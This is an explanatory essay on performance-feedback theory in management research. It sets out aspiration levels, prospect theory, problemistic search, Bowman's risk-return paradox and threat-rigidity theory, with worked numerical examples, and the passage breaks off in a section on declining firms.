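# Performance-feedback theory and risk-taking by firms that fall below their aspiration levels

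## Aspiration levels, performance shortfalls and the meanings of risk

Performance-feedback theory is a body of research on how organizations act when their results fall short of a level their managers consider acceptable. Researchers have applied it to decisions about research spending, acquisitions, product launches, pricing, entry into new markets, alliances and asset growth, according to the teaching summary *Performance Feedback Theory*.

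The theory's longest-running dispute is over whether firms that fall below their aspiration levels take more risks or fewer. Suppose that two firms fall behind the same rival. The managers of one borrow heavily to build a plant for a product that nobody has yet sold, while the managers of the other postpone new projects, move decisions up to head office and keep making what they have always made. The behavioral theory of the firm predicts the first reaction, as does prospect theory, a psychological account in which people who face a loss accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Threat-rigidity theory, which holds that people under threat use less information, centralize control and fall back on familiar routines, predicts the second. In *Less Likely to Fail*, Audia and Greve (2006) set out competing hypotheses about whether, when performance is already below the acceptable level, a further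 fall increases or reduces risk-taking. They argued that much depends on whether managers see a bad result as a gap they can repair or as a threat to the firm's survival.

Evidence can only decide between the two if "low performance" and "risk" have exact meanings, and researchers have given each of them several.

### Satisficing and the line between success and failure

Herbert Simon, a founder of the study of organizational decisions, argued that managers lack the information and time to compare every option, so they satisfice. This means they consider options one at a time and take the first that is good enough. For example, a manager who wants a return of at least 8% might receive three proposals, with expected returns of 5%, 8.5% and 12%, in that order. She would accept the one at 8.5% and never study the one at 12%.

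In their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, Richard Cyert and James March built a theory of the company on this habit of settling for "good enough". The aspiration level is the result that decision makers treat as the boundary between success and failure, and the shortfall is the distance by which performance lies below it. A shortfall sets off problemistic search, in which managers look for a solution until they have closed the gap.

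Greve distinguishes the goal dimension from the aspiration level in *Structuring the situation*. The goal dimension is what managers measure, such as profit, market share or accidents. The aspiration level is the point on that scale below which they may start looking for other courses of action. A firm can therefore succeed on one goal and fail on another in the same year. Most studies use only return on assets, which is a year's profit divided by the value of what the firm owns.

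The word "aspiration" can mislead, because in ordinary English it means an ambition, and some researchers use it that way. Luo and Shinkle (2024), for example, treat aspirations, goals and targets as the same thing, the performance that an organization desires. Older definitions also conflict. Greve (2009), in *Model*, quotes one from 1935, in which the aspiration level is what a person explicitly undertakes to reach, and another from 1990, in which it is a reference point that feels neutral. If managers announce a target of 15% but would be content with 8%, a result of 10% is a shortfall under the first definition and a success under the second. The relevant level in the dispute about risk is the one below which managers believe they have failed.

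Outsiders cannot read a firm's aspiration level off its accounts. Greve (2003) gives the example of General Motors in *Organizational Learning from Performance Feedback*. The company's share of the US car market fell from 49% in 1980 to below 40% in 1987. It was still very profitable and by far the largest car maker in the world, and most competitors would have been delighted with the same figures, but its managers were used to decades of dominance and felt that they were in a crisis. INSEAD (2020), the business school where Greve works, concludes that anyone who predicts a competitor's next move from its profits alone will usually be wrong.

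### Historical and social aspirations

Since managers seldom publish their aspiration levels, researchers usually reconstruct them from the information managers had. A historical aspiration level is based on the firm's own past results, and a social one on the results of comparable firms.

The standard formula for a historical aspiration is a running average:

new aspiration = a × old aspiration + (1 − a) × recent performance

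The weight on the old aspiration, a, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that a is 0.3, that managers used to regard a return of 10% as acceptable, and that the firm has just earned 6%. The new aspiration is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 6% = 7.2%, which is 2.8 percentage points lower after one bad year.

A low value of a gives more weight to recent performance. At 0.3, last year's performance makes up 70% of the new aspiration, the year before it 21%, and the year before that about 6%. Greve (2002) says that managers who focus on current performance adjust their aspirations quickly, while those who focus on past performance adjust them slowly. With a at 0.9, the firm in the example would have a new aspiration of 9.6% instead of 7.2%. Audia and Greve tried different values and kept those that best fitted the data, which gave 0.3 for return on assets. They thought this was what one would expect if managers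 believed their industry changed too fast for old results to be much of a guide.

The formula also allows a shortfall to close without any improvement in performance, as managers get used to the lower return. If the firm goes on earning 6% a year, its aspiration falls from 7.2% to 6.36% and then to about 6.1%, so the shortfall shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.36 and then to about 0.1.

Suppose the firm then recovers a little and earns 7.5% in a year when its historical aspiration is 7.2%. It has succeeded relative to its own record. But its rivals earned 9% on average, and if its managers take that average as their social aspiration, the firm is 1.5 points short. Researchers therefore need to know which aspiration the managers are using before they can make a definite prediction from a theory about what managers do after failure.

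Researchers have modelled aspirations in several ways, which Sinha, Bromiley and Joseph compare in *Aspiration Adaptation*. Cyert and March's original equation has a single aspiration, a weighted average of the old aspiration, the firm's own performance and the performance of comparable firms. Many later studies use separate historical and social aspirations and estimate the reaction to each. Others blend the two. If the historical aspiration is 7.2% and the social aspiration is 9%, equal weights give a blended aspiration of 8.1%, and a firm at 7.5% falls short. It would exceed its aspiration only if the social aspiration had a weight of less than one sixth. Under a switching rule, managers of a firm below the industry average aim for that average, while managers of a firm above it aim for slightly more than their own last result, typically 1.05 times as much.

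These are assumptions about how managers think, and most studies never observe the aspiration level. Among the exceptions, *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization* used actual targets from inside a company, and Sinha and colleagues used the sales targets of MBA students who were running simulated battery makers. In the students' data, the weights in Cyert and March's equation did not add up to one. The simulation was an unusual setting because it bankrupted teams for missing their targets, so this result does not refute the equation, but it is a reason to treat the running average as an approximation. When a study finds no reaction to a shortfall, either managers did not react or the researchers misestimated the aspiration level.

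Choosing the peer group is a further difficulty with social aspirations. Audia and Greve averaged the performance of the other firms in the same industry and year. *Self-assessment versus self-improvement motives* suggests that managers may instead look to direct rivals, competitors with the same strategy or the industry's top performers. *Knowing Your Place* proposes that managers track two levels at once, the best results in the peer group and the minimum needed to claim membership in it.

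Even when the peer group is settled, a firm can earn less than its peers' average and still rank high among them. *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations* (2025) distinguishes the wish to beat the average from the wish to hold a certain rank, such as a place in the top 5%. If the three rivals in the example earned 5%, 7% and 15%, the firm's 7.5% would be below their average of 9% but would still rank second out of four.

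### How to read a coefficient below the aspiration level

To find out whether managers react differently to success and to failure, researchers split performance into two variables at the aspiration level. The variable for performance above the aspiration level equals performance minus aspiration when that difference is positive, and zero otherwise. The variable for performance below it equals the same difference when it is negative, and zero otherwise. For the firm that earned 7.5%, the values in percentage points are as follows.

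| Yardstick | Aspiration level | Performance minus aspiration | "Above" variable | "Below" variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 7.2% | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Social | 9.0% | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

When performance is split into two variables, one for levels below the aspiration level and one for levels above it, a statistical model estimates a separate slope for each. Without the split, the model estimates one slope for the whole range. If risk-taking rises as performance approaches the aspiration level from below and falls again above it, a single slope averages the rise and the fall and may be near zero, as if performance did not matter. Audia and Greve noted that most earlier studies of organizational risk-taking had assumed a single slope.

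The sign of the below-aspiration coefficient is easy to get backwards. The variable is never positive, and it becomes more negative as performance gets worse. Suppose that the coefficient is +2. A firm one point below its aspiration gets 2 × (−1), which lowers its predicted risk-taking by 2. A firm three points below gets 2 × (−3), which lowers it by 6. So a positive coefficient means that risk-taking falls as performance falls, which is what threat rigidity predicts. With a coefficient of −2 the same two firms get +2 and +6, and the firm in deeper trouble takes more risk, as the behavioral theory of the firm predicts. A reader who takes "positive" to mean "a bigger shortfall brings more risk" will draw the opposite conclusion from the one in the data. (If a study entered the shortfall as a positive distance, aspiration minus performance, every sign would flip, so the coding needs checking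 before the coefficient does.)

Above the aspiration level the intuitive reading works. A negative coefficient there means that managers take less risk the further they are ahead.

The main coefficient on performance is also easy to misread when a study lets the slope depend on another feature of the firm. Audia and Greve rescaled firm size so that the smallest shipbuilder in their sample, with 538 employees, scored 0 and the largest, with 78,104, scored 1. With this scaling, the main coefficient gives the slope for the smallest firm only. The slope for the largest firm is the main coefficient plus the coefficient on the product of performance and size. In an invented example, a main coefficient of +4 and a product coefficient of −10 would give a slope of +4 for the smallest firm and −6 for the largest. As performance fell, the smallest firm would take less risk and the largest would take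 more.

### Four things that researchers call risk

The outcome variable causes as much confusion. Studies of shortfalls report effects on "risk-taking" or on the firm's "response", and they use those terms for at least four different things.

In the classical theory of choice, risk is variance, the spread of possible outcomes around their average. In their 1987 paper *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, March and Shapira concluded that managers do take risks, but by a process rather different from weighing an average against a variance. Variance is still convenient because anyone with a firm's accounts can calculate how much its returns moved from year to year. But returns also move for reasons that no manager chose. An oil shock sharply changes every shipbuilder's profits, even if its managers have done nothing.

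Other researchers measure risk-taking by a specific investment with an uncertain payoff. Audia and Greve studied factory expansion by Japanese shipbuilders. Demand for ships swings widely, and managers who expanded at the wrong moment could not undo it, because the machinery was too specialized to sell easily and firms at the time guaranteed their workers lifetime employment. This measure reflects managers' decisions much more closely than variance does. But it covers only one decision, and a firm that has stopped building factories may be making a risky acquisition instead.

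A third group of studies measures organizational change, such as a new strategy, a new market or a new set of alliances. In his 2003 book, Greve treats such change as risky because the results of strategic change are nearly always uncertain, so large gains and large losses are both possible. But change can also reduce risk, as when managers sell their most volatile division and retreat to their steadiest product. Managers can also increase risk without changing strategy, for example by doubling the budget of an existing gamble. Evidence that firms change more after a shortfall therefore does not by itself show that they take more risk.

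All three of these concern business risk, the uncertainty about the firm's own returns from a decision such as an investment or a launch. Safety risk is the chance that a firm's product or operations harm people, including outsiders who have no stake in its profits. One risk can rise while the other falls. A drug company that pays for an additional large trial stakes more of its own money on an uncertain product but makes patients safer. A chemical company that inspects its tanks half as often saves a predictable sum but puts the neighbors in greater danger, and its yearly returns may look steady until a tank bursts. In *Structuring the situation*, Greve lists safety next to profitability among the goals that organizations pursue separately. To find out how missing a profit goal affects safety, researchers have to count accidents, recalls or injuries, because data on investment and returns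 don't measure it.

### Slack and the survival point

Two firms with the same shortfall may still be in very different positions, because one can afford a mistake and the other cannot.

Slack means resources beyond what a firm needs to keep running. *Performance Feedback Theory* gives excess cash and unused credit lines as examples. Slack cushions a firm in bad years and pays for experiments that a tighter budget would rule out. Managers who have plenty of it may start looking for new ideas even when performance is satisfactory.

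The survival point is the level of performance or resources at which the firm fails. Audia and Greve point out that it always lies below the aspiration level, since managers aspire to more than survival. How far below depends on the firm's resources. A firm with large reserves can survive several years of losses, so its survival point is low, while a firm with few resources may fail after a small shortfall. Audia and Greve count factories and a large workforce as protection along with slack, although neither is idle. They use the number of employees as their measure, which is rough because a huge firm can still run out of cash.

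Suppose two firms have an aspiration level of 7.2% and both earn a return of 4%, a shortfall of 3.2 points. One has large cash reserves and would fail only if its return fell to −10%, 14 points below its current level. The other owes its banks so much that it would fail if its return fell by one point, to 3%. A statistical model that includes only the shortfall treats these two firms as identical.

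## The view that a shortfall makes firms take more risk

The oldest prediction about firms in trouble is that managers take more risk once performance falls below the aspiration level, and more still as the shortfall grows. This prediction does not take the survival point into account. Two mechanisms could produce the increase in risk-taking. Under problemistic search, managers respond to a shortfall by looking for new courses of action, and some of those they find are risky. Under prospect theory, a shortfall makes managers more willing to accept gambles they would have turned down in a good year, including gambles they already knew about.

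### Problemistic search

Cyert and March thought that managers search by simple rules. They look first near the symptom of the problem and near what the firm already does, and they search more widely only if this fails.

When a dishwasher maker's sales drop by a tenth, its managers will probably start in the sales department, with a discount or an advertising campaign. If sales stay low, they may redesign the machine, and if that doesn't help either, they may buy a company that makes a different product. They can end the discount next month, but they cannot easily undo the acquisition. The firm's risk therefore rises as the search for a solution continues, even if its managers have no desire to take risks.

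In his 2003 book, Greve describes this response to a shortfall as simple self-regulation. For example, a profit-maximizing manager at a dishwasher maker would buy another company whenever the expected return justified the price, regardless of dishwasher sales, but a manager engaged in problemistic search considers the purchase because sales are down and drops the idea if they recover.

The theory also has to explain why managers adopt the risky options they find. Greve argues that the same risk appeals less to managers of successful firms than to managers of unsuccessful ones. Managers whose firms are ahead may have plenty of ideas for increasing their lead, but they often reject them as untried. After a bad year, they may approve the same proposal even though its odds have not changed.

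Greve's main example is again General Motors, which was losing customers to Japanese carmakers in the 1980s. The company began building cars jointly with Toyota, bought stakes in Suzuki, Isuzu, Nissan and Daewoo, and created the Saturn brand under a separate subsidiary. Both Saturn and the Asian alliances concentrated on small cars, where General Motors had lost the most ground, so the managers were searching close to the problem, but their solutions departed from the company's usual practices. General Motors had usually made its own parts or bought them by competitive bidding, but now it took stakes in key suppliers, as Japanese firms did. It put Saturn in Tennessee, outside its Midwestern manufacturing belt, and let the subsidiary try new methods of design, production and marketing.

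General Motors' largest outlay fits the theory less well. The company eventually spent $40 billion on automating its factories, but it announced the program in 1979, before its loss of market share had become an obvious problem, so the shortfall cannot explain why the program started. At most, it may help explain why managers kept going when lower sales suggested they would end up with too many factories.

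Greve also gives two smaller examples. Nichia Chemical, a small Japanese company, had entered one semiconductor market after another and lost to established competitors every time. In 1988 it began research on blue light-emitting diodes, which much larger firms had failed to develop, and it became the first company to sell one. Apple illustrates the other half of the theory, that firms see less reason to change when they are performing well. In the late 1980s it earned so much by selling at high prices and low volumes that its managers did not consider the long-term consequences, and they began competing for market share only after performance fell.

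These cases illustrate the theory but are poor evidence for it. When a troubled firm changes course, people call it a turnaround if the firm recovers and floundering if it fails, so a collection of famous turnarounds will overstate how much change helps firms in trouble. Greve himself remarks that there are so many organizations that one could probably find cases to support any theory of why they change, even one about sunspots.

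### Prospect theory

Prospect theory has no search in it. It begins with a person who already has the options in front of them.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the theory in 1979, in *Prospect Theory*. In one experiment, which used hypothetical sums, they asked 95 people to choose between receiving 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of receiving 4,000. Although the gamble was worth 3,200 on average, 80% took the certain 3,000. The same people then chose between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. This gamble was worse on average than the certain loss, but 92% took it.

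Two features of the theory account for such choices. People judge an outcome by whether it is a gain or a loss from some reference point, not by how much they own in the end. They also treat probabilities as if some were larger and others smaller than they are. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on both. They ran 25 graduate students through three one-hour sessions of choices between gambles and sure amounts, and the typical (median) student valued money like this:

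value of a gain of x = x^0.88

value of a loss of x = −2.25 × x^0.88

Because the exponent is less than 1, each further dollar matters a little less than the one before. Losing $200 is only about 1.84 times as bad as losing $100. The 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. When Tversky and Kahneman offered students a coin flip that could lose $50, the median student would accept only if they could win at least $101.

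Loss aversion, the most famous part of prospect theory, does not explain why people gamble when they face losses, though people often assume it does. When every possible outcome is a loss, the loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 multiplies the value of both options equally, so it does not affect which one people choose. When a gamble could end in either a gain or a loss, loss aversion makes people more cautious.

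Much of the work is done by the treatment of probabilities. In the theory, people multiply the value of a loss by a decision weight, w, instead of by its probability, p:

w = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

This formula gives a 5% chance of a loss a weight of about 11% and an 80% chance a weight of about 67%. (For gains the exponent is 0.61, which bends the curve slightly more.)

The 1992 numbers can be applied to the 1979 choice. The certain loss of 3,000 has a value of about −2,580. A loss of 4,000 has a value of about −3,330, and multiplying this by its decision weight of 0.67 gives the gamble a value of about −2,230. The gamble is less bad, so people take it. If they weighted the loss at its true probability of 80%, the gamble would have a value of about −2,660 and the certain loss would be slightly better. With these numbers, people gamble because they give too little weight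 to a loss that is likely but not certain.

Researchers who apply prospect theory to firms use the aspiration level as the reference point. If managers regard 8% as an acceptable return, a return of 4% is a loss of 4 points, even though the firm is profitable. Suppose they can either cut costs, which is certain to halve the shortfall, or launch a product that has an equal chance of closing it completely and of doing nothing. Both options reduce the shortfall by 2 points on average. With the 1992 parameter estimates, cost-cutting has a value of about −4.1 and the launch about −3.5, so prospect theory predicts the launch. Problemistic search, however, suggests that managers would probably try cost-cutting first, because it is closer to what the firm already does, and then look for ways to close the remaining 2 points.

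### Likely losses and rare disasters

In prospect theory, whether people facing a loss take a gamble depends on how likely the loss is. Tversky and Kahneman called the result a fourfold pattern. They counted a choice as risk-seeking if the student valued the gamble at more than its average payoff. The percentages of risk-seeking choices were as follows.

| | Probability of 10% or less | Probability of 50% or more |
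|---|---|---|
| Gains | 78% | 10% |
| Losses | 20% | 87% |

Of the 25 students, 22 individually showed all four parts of the pattern, so it was not just a product of averaging different people together.

In the bottom row, the median student treated a 95% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to losing $84 for certain. Someone with that preference would refuse to pay $90 to avoid the gamble, even though its average loss is $95. But the median student treated a 5% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to losing $8 for certain. The average loss is only $5, so the student would pay more than that to avoid the gamble, as people do when they buy insurance.

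A manager who chose like these students would bet on a doubtful product to avoid a probable failure, but would also pay too much for fire insurance. Bold investments by firms in trouble therefore don't show that those firms have stopped caring about unlikely disasters. Under the fourfold pattern, managers would tend to pay for a safety measure that removes a small chance of a large loss.

The theory makes no definite prediction about extremely rare events. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or neglect it completely, and they recommended their formula only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. If a storage tank has a one-in-10,000 chance of bursting in any year, managers might spend heavily on preventing it or never consider it. Predicting which would require knowing something about the managers that isn't in the equations, such as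 whether they had recently heard of a tank that burst.

### Bowman's paradox

The first large body of evidence from companies came from Edward Bowman, a management scholar at MIT, who was studying the relation between risk and profit rather than testing either mechanism. In *A Risk/Return Paradox for Strategic Management*, Bowman (1980) found that within most industries, more profitable companies had steadier profits. Economists generally expect risk and profit to rise together, because managers who dislike risk will take on a risky project only when it promises a higher return.

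He measured profit by return on equity (a year's after-tax profit divided by the shareholders' stake in the company) and calculated the average and variance of each company's returns over several years. He then split the companies in each industry into high and low halves on each measure. Among 13 steel companies, five had high returns and low variance, and five had low returns and high variance. Only three fitted the textbook pattern, with both measures high or both low.

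Bowman then studied 1,572 companies in 85 industries, using data from 1968 to 1976. High returns went with low variance in 56 industries and with high variance in 21, and the other eight were ties. Michael Treacy, also at MIT, repeated the analysis with a different database and a more sensitive statistical test. He found a negative relation between returns and variance in 43 of 54 industries, and in 39 after allowing for company size.

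One of Bowman's explanations was a version of problemistic search, in which unprofitable firms may be under pressure to make risky commitments that profitable firms have no need to make. He also suggested that good managers might both raise profits and keep them steady, and that managers of profitable firms have more room to shift reported income from good years to bad ones. He saw that part of the result could be arithmetic, since a single year of losses lowers a company's average return and raises its variance. Because he measured return and variance over the same years, his data could not show that poor returns came before the risk-taking, as they must have done if they caused it.

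Prospect theory allows a sharper test, because if managers take more risk below their reference point and less above it, the relation between risk and return should change direction there. Avi Fiegenbaum and Howard Thomas looked for this change in 1988 in the accounts of US companies, using each industry's median return as the reference point. Below the median, companies with lower returns had more variable returns. Above it, the relation was positive, as textbook theory predicts. They found the same pattern within and across industries and in every period they studied. Chou, Chou and Ko (2009) call their explanation perhaps the most interesting of the competing explanations of Bowman's paradox.

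The change in direction of the relation between risk and return at the median is stronger evidence than Bowman's overall result, because good management alone would not obviously produce it. If better managers earned more and had steadier profits, the relation should stay negative above the median. But the test still uses variance to measure risk, and it relies on the researchers' guess that managers treated the industry median as their aspiration level.

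Bowman's overall result also depends on the period. *Dynamic and Risk Measurement Perspectives on Bowman's Risk-Return Paradox for Strategic Management* (Fiegenbaum and Thomas, 1986) found that it held in the 1970s but was not stable over time. Bowman had noticed that two studies that contradicted him used earlier data, which included the unusually profitable decade that ended in the mid-1960s. A defender of prospect theory could reply that few firms fall short in a boom, so most are above their reference point and therefore cautious. This reply works only if managers compare their firm's performance with a fixed target or with its own past, since about half of all firms are below their industry's median in any decade.

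### Radio stations that changed format

In *Performance, Aspirations, and Risky Organizational Change* (1998), Greve directly examined American radio stations' decisions about whether to change format, for instance from country music to news. Changing format is a gamble for a station because many of its listeners will leave at once and nobody knows how many new ones will come.

According to INSEAD, Greve had collected figures on stations' market shares and formats for an unrelated dissertation, and in 1993 he realized he could use them to test Cyert and March's theory. Researchers had broadly accepted the theory for thirty years with little evidence. Greve used each station's own earlier audience share and the shares of other stations in its market as aspiration levels, and estimated separate effects for performance above and below them.

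This design avoids two problems with Bowman's. It measures managers' choices and relates them to the station's earlier results, so nobody can mistake a gamble's bad outcome for its cause.

Stations were more likely to change format when they fell short, as the theory predicts, but the chance of a change increased only slightly as performance dropped below the aspiration level, while it fell steeply as performance rose above it. Greve treats this as a general pattern in his 2003 book, where he writes that an improvement in performance often reduces the rate of change considerably, while a deterioration of the same size barely raises it. In a hypothetical example, a station exactly at its aspiration level might have a 10% chance of changing format. That chance might drop to 5% if its audience share rose by a point, and rise to 11% if its share fell by a point.

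Greve's explanation is that managers are willing to believe all is well until they have strong proof otherwise, and that organizations have powerful defenses against radical change. This would also explain how critics could accuse General Motors of passivity despite its many new projects, since a firm can respond to failure but do too little to fix the problem.

Because the response is lopsided, a finding that poor performers change more than good performers may not show that shortfalls make firms take more risk. Most of the difference could come from successful firms changing very little. The evidence would then show that success makes managers cautious, not that failure makes them reckless, and it would be a much weaker basis for predicting what a firm will do as it falls further behind.

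Studies that assume a single slope cannot distinguish firms' responses above the aspiration level from their responses below it. In 2006, Audia and Greve described evidence of risk-seeking below the aspiration level as relatively rare. They listed four studies, published between 1996 and 2004, that had examined the two sides separately and found such risk-seeking, including Greve's work on radio stations. In their own study of shipbuilders, the response also depended on firm size.

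### From individuals to organizations

Barberis (2012), in *Thirty Years of Prospect Theory in Economics*, describes the theory as widely regarded as the best available account of how people evaluate risk in experimental settings, but companies make decisions under different conditions. The students in the 1992 experiment knew the exact odds of every gamble, decided for themselves and answered to nobody. When a company decides whether to launch a product, managers have to guess the odds and answer to others for the result, several departments have a say, and people disagree about whether the firm is failing.

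Part of this objection can be answered, because professionals do not seem to be immune to the way ordinary people handle probability. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers two choices between bets on the next day's movement in the Dow Jones index. Each time, one bet offered a better chance of $25,000 and the other a smaller chance of $75,000. The two problems differed only in that the first added $25,000 to both bets if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points. This identical addition should not have changed anyone's preference. But it turned the first bet into a certain $25,000, and 53% of the managers chose the certain $25,000 in the first problem and the smaller chance of $75,000 in the second. Tversky and Kahneman also cite a study in which experienced oil executives showed the fourfold pattern, though again with hypothetical money.

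The theory can in principle apply to decisions without stated odds, because its 1992 version covers events whose probabilities nobody knows. Tversky and Kahneman also report that people often prefer betting on something in their own area of competence, where the odds are vague, to betting on a matched game of chance with clear odds. Managers who believe they understand their industry may therefore be quite comfortable betting on it. However, the weights in the formula came from gambles with stated probabilities, and there is no good reason to expect the same numbers to apply to managers' decisions.

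Greve replies that the same pattern appears in experiments on individuals and in high-stakes decisions by professional managers, so each line of research makes the other more credible. This is a fair argument that the pattern exists but a weaker one that prospect theory explains it, because problemistic search predicts much the same behavior without any assumption about how people weigh probabilities.

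The strongest part of the objection is that managers, unlike experimental subjects, need other people's money and consent to gamble. *How aspiration and expectation shortfalls drive strategic investments* (2021) tested this on large and medium-sized US companies in the S&P 1500 index from 1992 to 2010. Companies that missed their aspirations made larger strategic investments, as both mechanisms predict, but those that missed expectations made smaller ones. The paper attributes the smaller investments to managers' loss of power and discretion. A bad year can therefore make managers more willing to take risks but less able to do so, and prospect theory explains only the change in willingness.

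### Searching without taking risks

Problemistic search alone does not explain why a shortfall would make firms take more risk, because firms can search without doing so. A firm that falls short may hire consultants, study its competitors and run dozens of small trials, then adopt a method that every rival has used safely for years. That firm has probably reduced its risk. General Motors' joint production with Toyota was a large change but a fairly cautious one, since Toyota already knew how to make small cars well.

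Greve accepts this distinction and organizes his evidence around it. He treats research and development spending as the most direct sign of search because it pays for the search itself. Launching an innovation requires both a successful search and a manager willing to accept the risk. Building a factory or changing strategy also reflects both search and willingness to take risks. If a shortfall raised research budgets but not the number of launches, managers would probably be searching more without becoming more willing to take risks, though it could also be that the research had not yet produced anything worth launching.

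To change a radio station's format, managers had to think of a new one and be willing to lose existing listeners. The decision alone does not show which of these the shortfall affected. Greve's result therefore supports the prediction that firms make risky changes more often when they fall short, but it cannot show that their managers became more willing to take risks. Few studies measure change and risk-taking separately in the same firms, though *Disentangling Risk and Change* (Kacperczyk, Beckman and Moliterno, 2015) did so with 3,225 mutual funds.

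## The view that a threat makes organizations rigid

Problemistic search theory predicts that managers search harder for new courses of action when their firm falls below its aspiration level. Threat-rigidity theory, which Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) set out in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, predicts that managers under threat search less and rely on what they already know.

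Staw and colleagues defined a threat as an event in the environment that is about to harm a person, a group or an organization. The harm has yet to happen, whereas a shortfall is measured from past results, so a firm can have one without the other. Managers may feel no threat after a bad year if they expect results to recover, and may feel a serious one despite record profits if a rival has just patented a better product. The theory therefore applies to a firm below its aspiration level only if its managers expect further harm.

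### From threat to routine

Suppose a bus maker's largest rival unveils an electric bus that costs less to run than any diesel. Over the following weeks, more reports arrive from dealers, engineers, journalists and worried customers than the managers can absorb, so they stop reading most of them and rely on what they already know about selling buses. The chief executive takes over decisions on price and design that department heads used to make. The company also cuts costs, starting with research that won't earn money for years. The managers then do what they know best and bring out a slightly better diesel bus at a discount.

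*Creativity During Threat to Organizational Survival* (Halinski, Boekhorst and colleagues, 2023) lists the three steps in this example: restricted information, tighter control and the conservation of resources. Each step makes the others harder to reverse. When fewer people make the decisions, fewer people's objections count. After the research department has lost its budget, nobody is left to design an electric bus even if the managers change their minds.

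Staw and colleagues thought that threat makes individuals, groups and whole organizations rigid in much the same way. For individuals, they relied on stress experiments, mostly from the 1940s and 1950s. People under stress attend to fewer things and repeat the response they have learned best. For example, a driver whose car slides on ice may stamp on the brake, because that has always worked on dry roads.

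The prediction for groups depends on where the members think the threat comes from and whether they expect to overcome it. If they blame an outside cause and expect to overcome the threat, they become more united, support their leader and put pressure on anyone who disagrees. If they blame the group's own failings, or expect to lose, the group becomes less united, the leader's position weakens and people start to dissent. For example, if the bus maker's directors decide that the chief executive ignored electric buses for ten years, they may well replace him and listen to the engineers he overruled.

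Staw and colleagues also used this argument to question groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for how close-knit groups can talk themselves into bad decisions. Every case from which Janis developed the idea involved an external threat, so the threat, rather than the group's closeness, may have caused the bad decisions. Staw and colleagues cited an experiment in which making a group more cohesive did not worsen its decisions, contrary to Janis's prediction.

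Their evidence on organizations came from studies of crises and cutbacks. They collected no new data at any of the three levels, and they warned that the studies they combined used overlapping rather than equivalent ideas of threat and control, which made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. For example, a volunteer who misses a clue in a laboratory and a company that moves its budget decisions to head office may be behaving alike for different reasons.

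### When falling back on routine helps

Staw and colleagues thought that threat rigidity could help or harm an organization, although people often cite it as a kind of organizational illness. If the threat is familiar and the environment is changing only gradually, a response that worked before will probably work again, and an organization that carries it out quickly and under firm direction may do better than one that stops to debate. If the environment has changed so much that past experience no longer applies, the same response makes the threat worse. They concluded that rigidity can raise either an organization's chance of surviving or its chance of dying out. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a later review for emergency managers, reaches a similar conclusion about large and unforeseen threats.

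The bus maker's discount would be a sensible response if a rival had merely cut its prices, but it is a poor response to a new kind of engine. Managers have to tell the two situations apart just when, according to the theory, they have stopped taking in the information they need to do so.

### Wanting security

Managers below their aspiration level may also avoid risk because they still want to avoid the worst outcomes, whether or not their attention has narrowed. The psychologist Lola Lopes argued in *Between Hope and Fear* (1987) that people who choose between risky options want to reach their aspiration level, but also have a general leaning towards security (avoiding the worst outcomes) or potential (keeping the best outcomes within reach).

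Suppose a manager considers an 8% return acceptable. She can cut costs, which will return 4% for certain, or launch a product that is equally likely to return 9% or 0%. With the 1992 parameter estimates, prospect theory values cost-cutting at about −7.6 and the launch at about −5.9, so it predicts that she will launch the product. In Lopes's theory, the manager's two concerns favor different options. Her aspiration favors the launch, because only the launch can reach 8%. Her concern for security favors cost-cutting, because a security-minded person gives the better outcome less weight than its probability warrants. If she squares that probability, for instance, the launch is worth 0.25 × 9% = 2.25%, less than the certain 4%. Lopes expected cautious people who face losses to be torn, and to choose less consistently than prospect theory implies.

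This manager understands the launch but turns it down because she cannot bear the thought of earning nothing. A manager affected by threat rigidity might never have seriously considered it. Neither firm launches anything, so they look the same from outside, but they should respond to different remedies. A well-researched proposal from an outsider might persuade the rigid manager but would do little to persuade the security-minded one, who would be more interested in a partner willing to share the loss.

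### Threats to resources and threats to control

Prospect theory and threat-rigidity theory could both be right if they describe different kinds of threat. George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues proposed in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change* (2006) that prospect theory applies when managers expect to lose something tangible, such as money, and threat rigidity when they expect to lose control over what happens to them. The experiments behind prospect theory offered people clear gambles over money or lives, whereas the organizational studies that Staw and colleagues reviewed mostly concerned chaotic situations in which nobody knew what any action would lead to.

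George and colleagues give an example of each from earlier research. A university that stood to lose funding departed from the norm by adopting new budgeting practices. Activist organizations that wanted to keep control of their affairs adopted the structures and procedures their constituents expected.

In an earlier study, *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber (2001) tested the distinction by separating the kind of threat in each theory and comparing two models. In one, threats and opportunities led directly to different actions, and in the other the effect also depended on the characteristics of the organization. Threats had the predicted effects in both models, but opportunities did not. This is a bigger problem for prospect theory, which clearly predicts that people facing gains will be cautious, than for Staw and colleagues,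 who said little about opportunities.

The distinction is harder to apply to a particular firm. In the studies that George and colleagues cite, the correlation between managers' ratings of the two dimensions ranged from 0.50 to 0.56, so either rating accounts for only about 25% to 31% of the variation in the other. Managers can evidently tell a loss of resources from a loss of control, but many events involve both. The rival's electric bus will reduce the bus maker's sales, and it also means that someone else now decides where the industry is going. George and colleagues suggest that managers who cannot tell which kind of threat they face will hedge by making a real change of one sort and a symbolic gesture of the other. The bus maker might show an electric prototype at trade fairs while its factories keep building diesels.

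### Firms in decline

Researchers on organizational decline had long argued that shrinking firms give up their riskier activities, above all innovation, and decline faster as a result. Wiseman and Bromiley (1996), in *Toward a Model of Risk in Declining Organizations*, tested this by following 344 low-performing firms in 19 manufacturing industries over time. They measured decline by changes in a firm's size and risk by uncertainty in its income. They controlled for each firm's earlier risk and performance, which helps to separate cause from effect.

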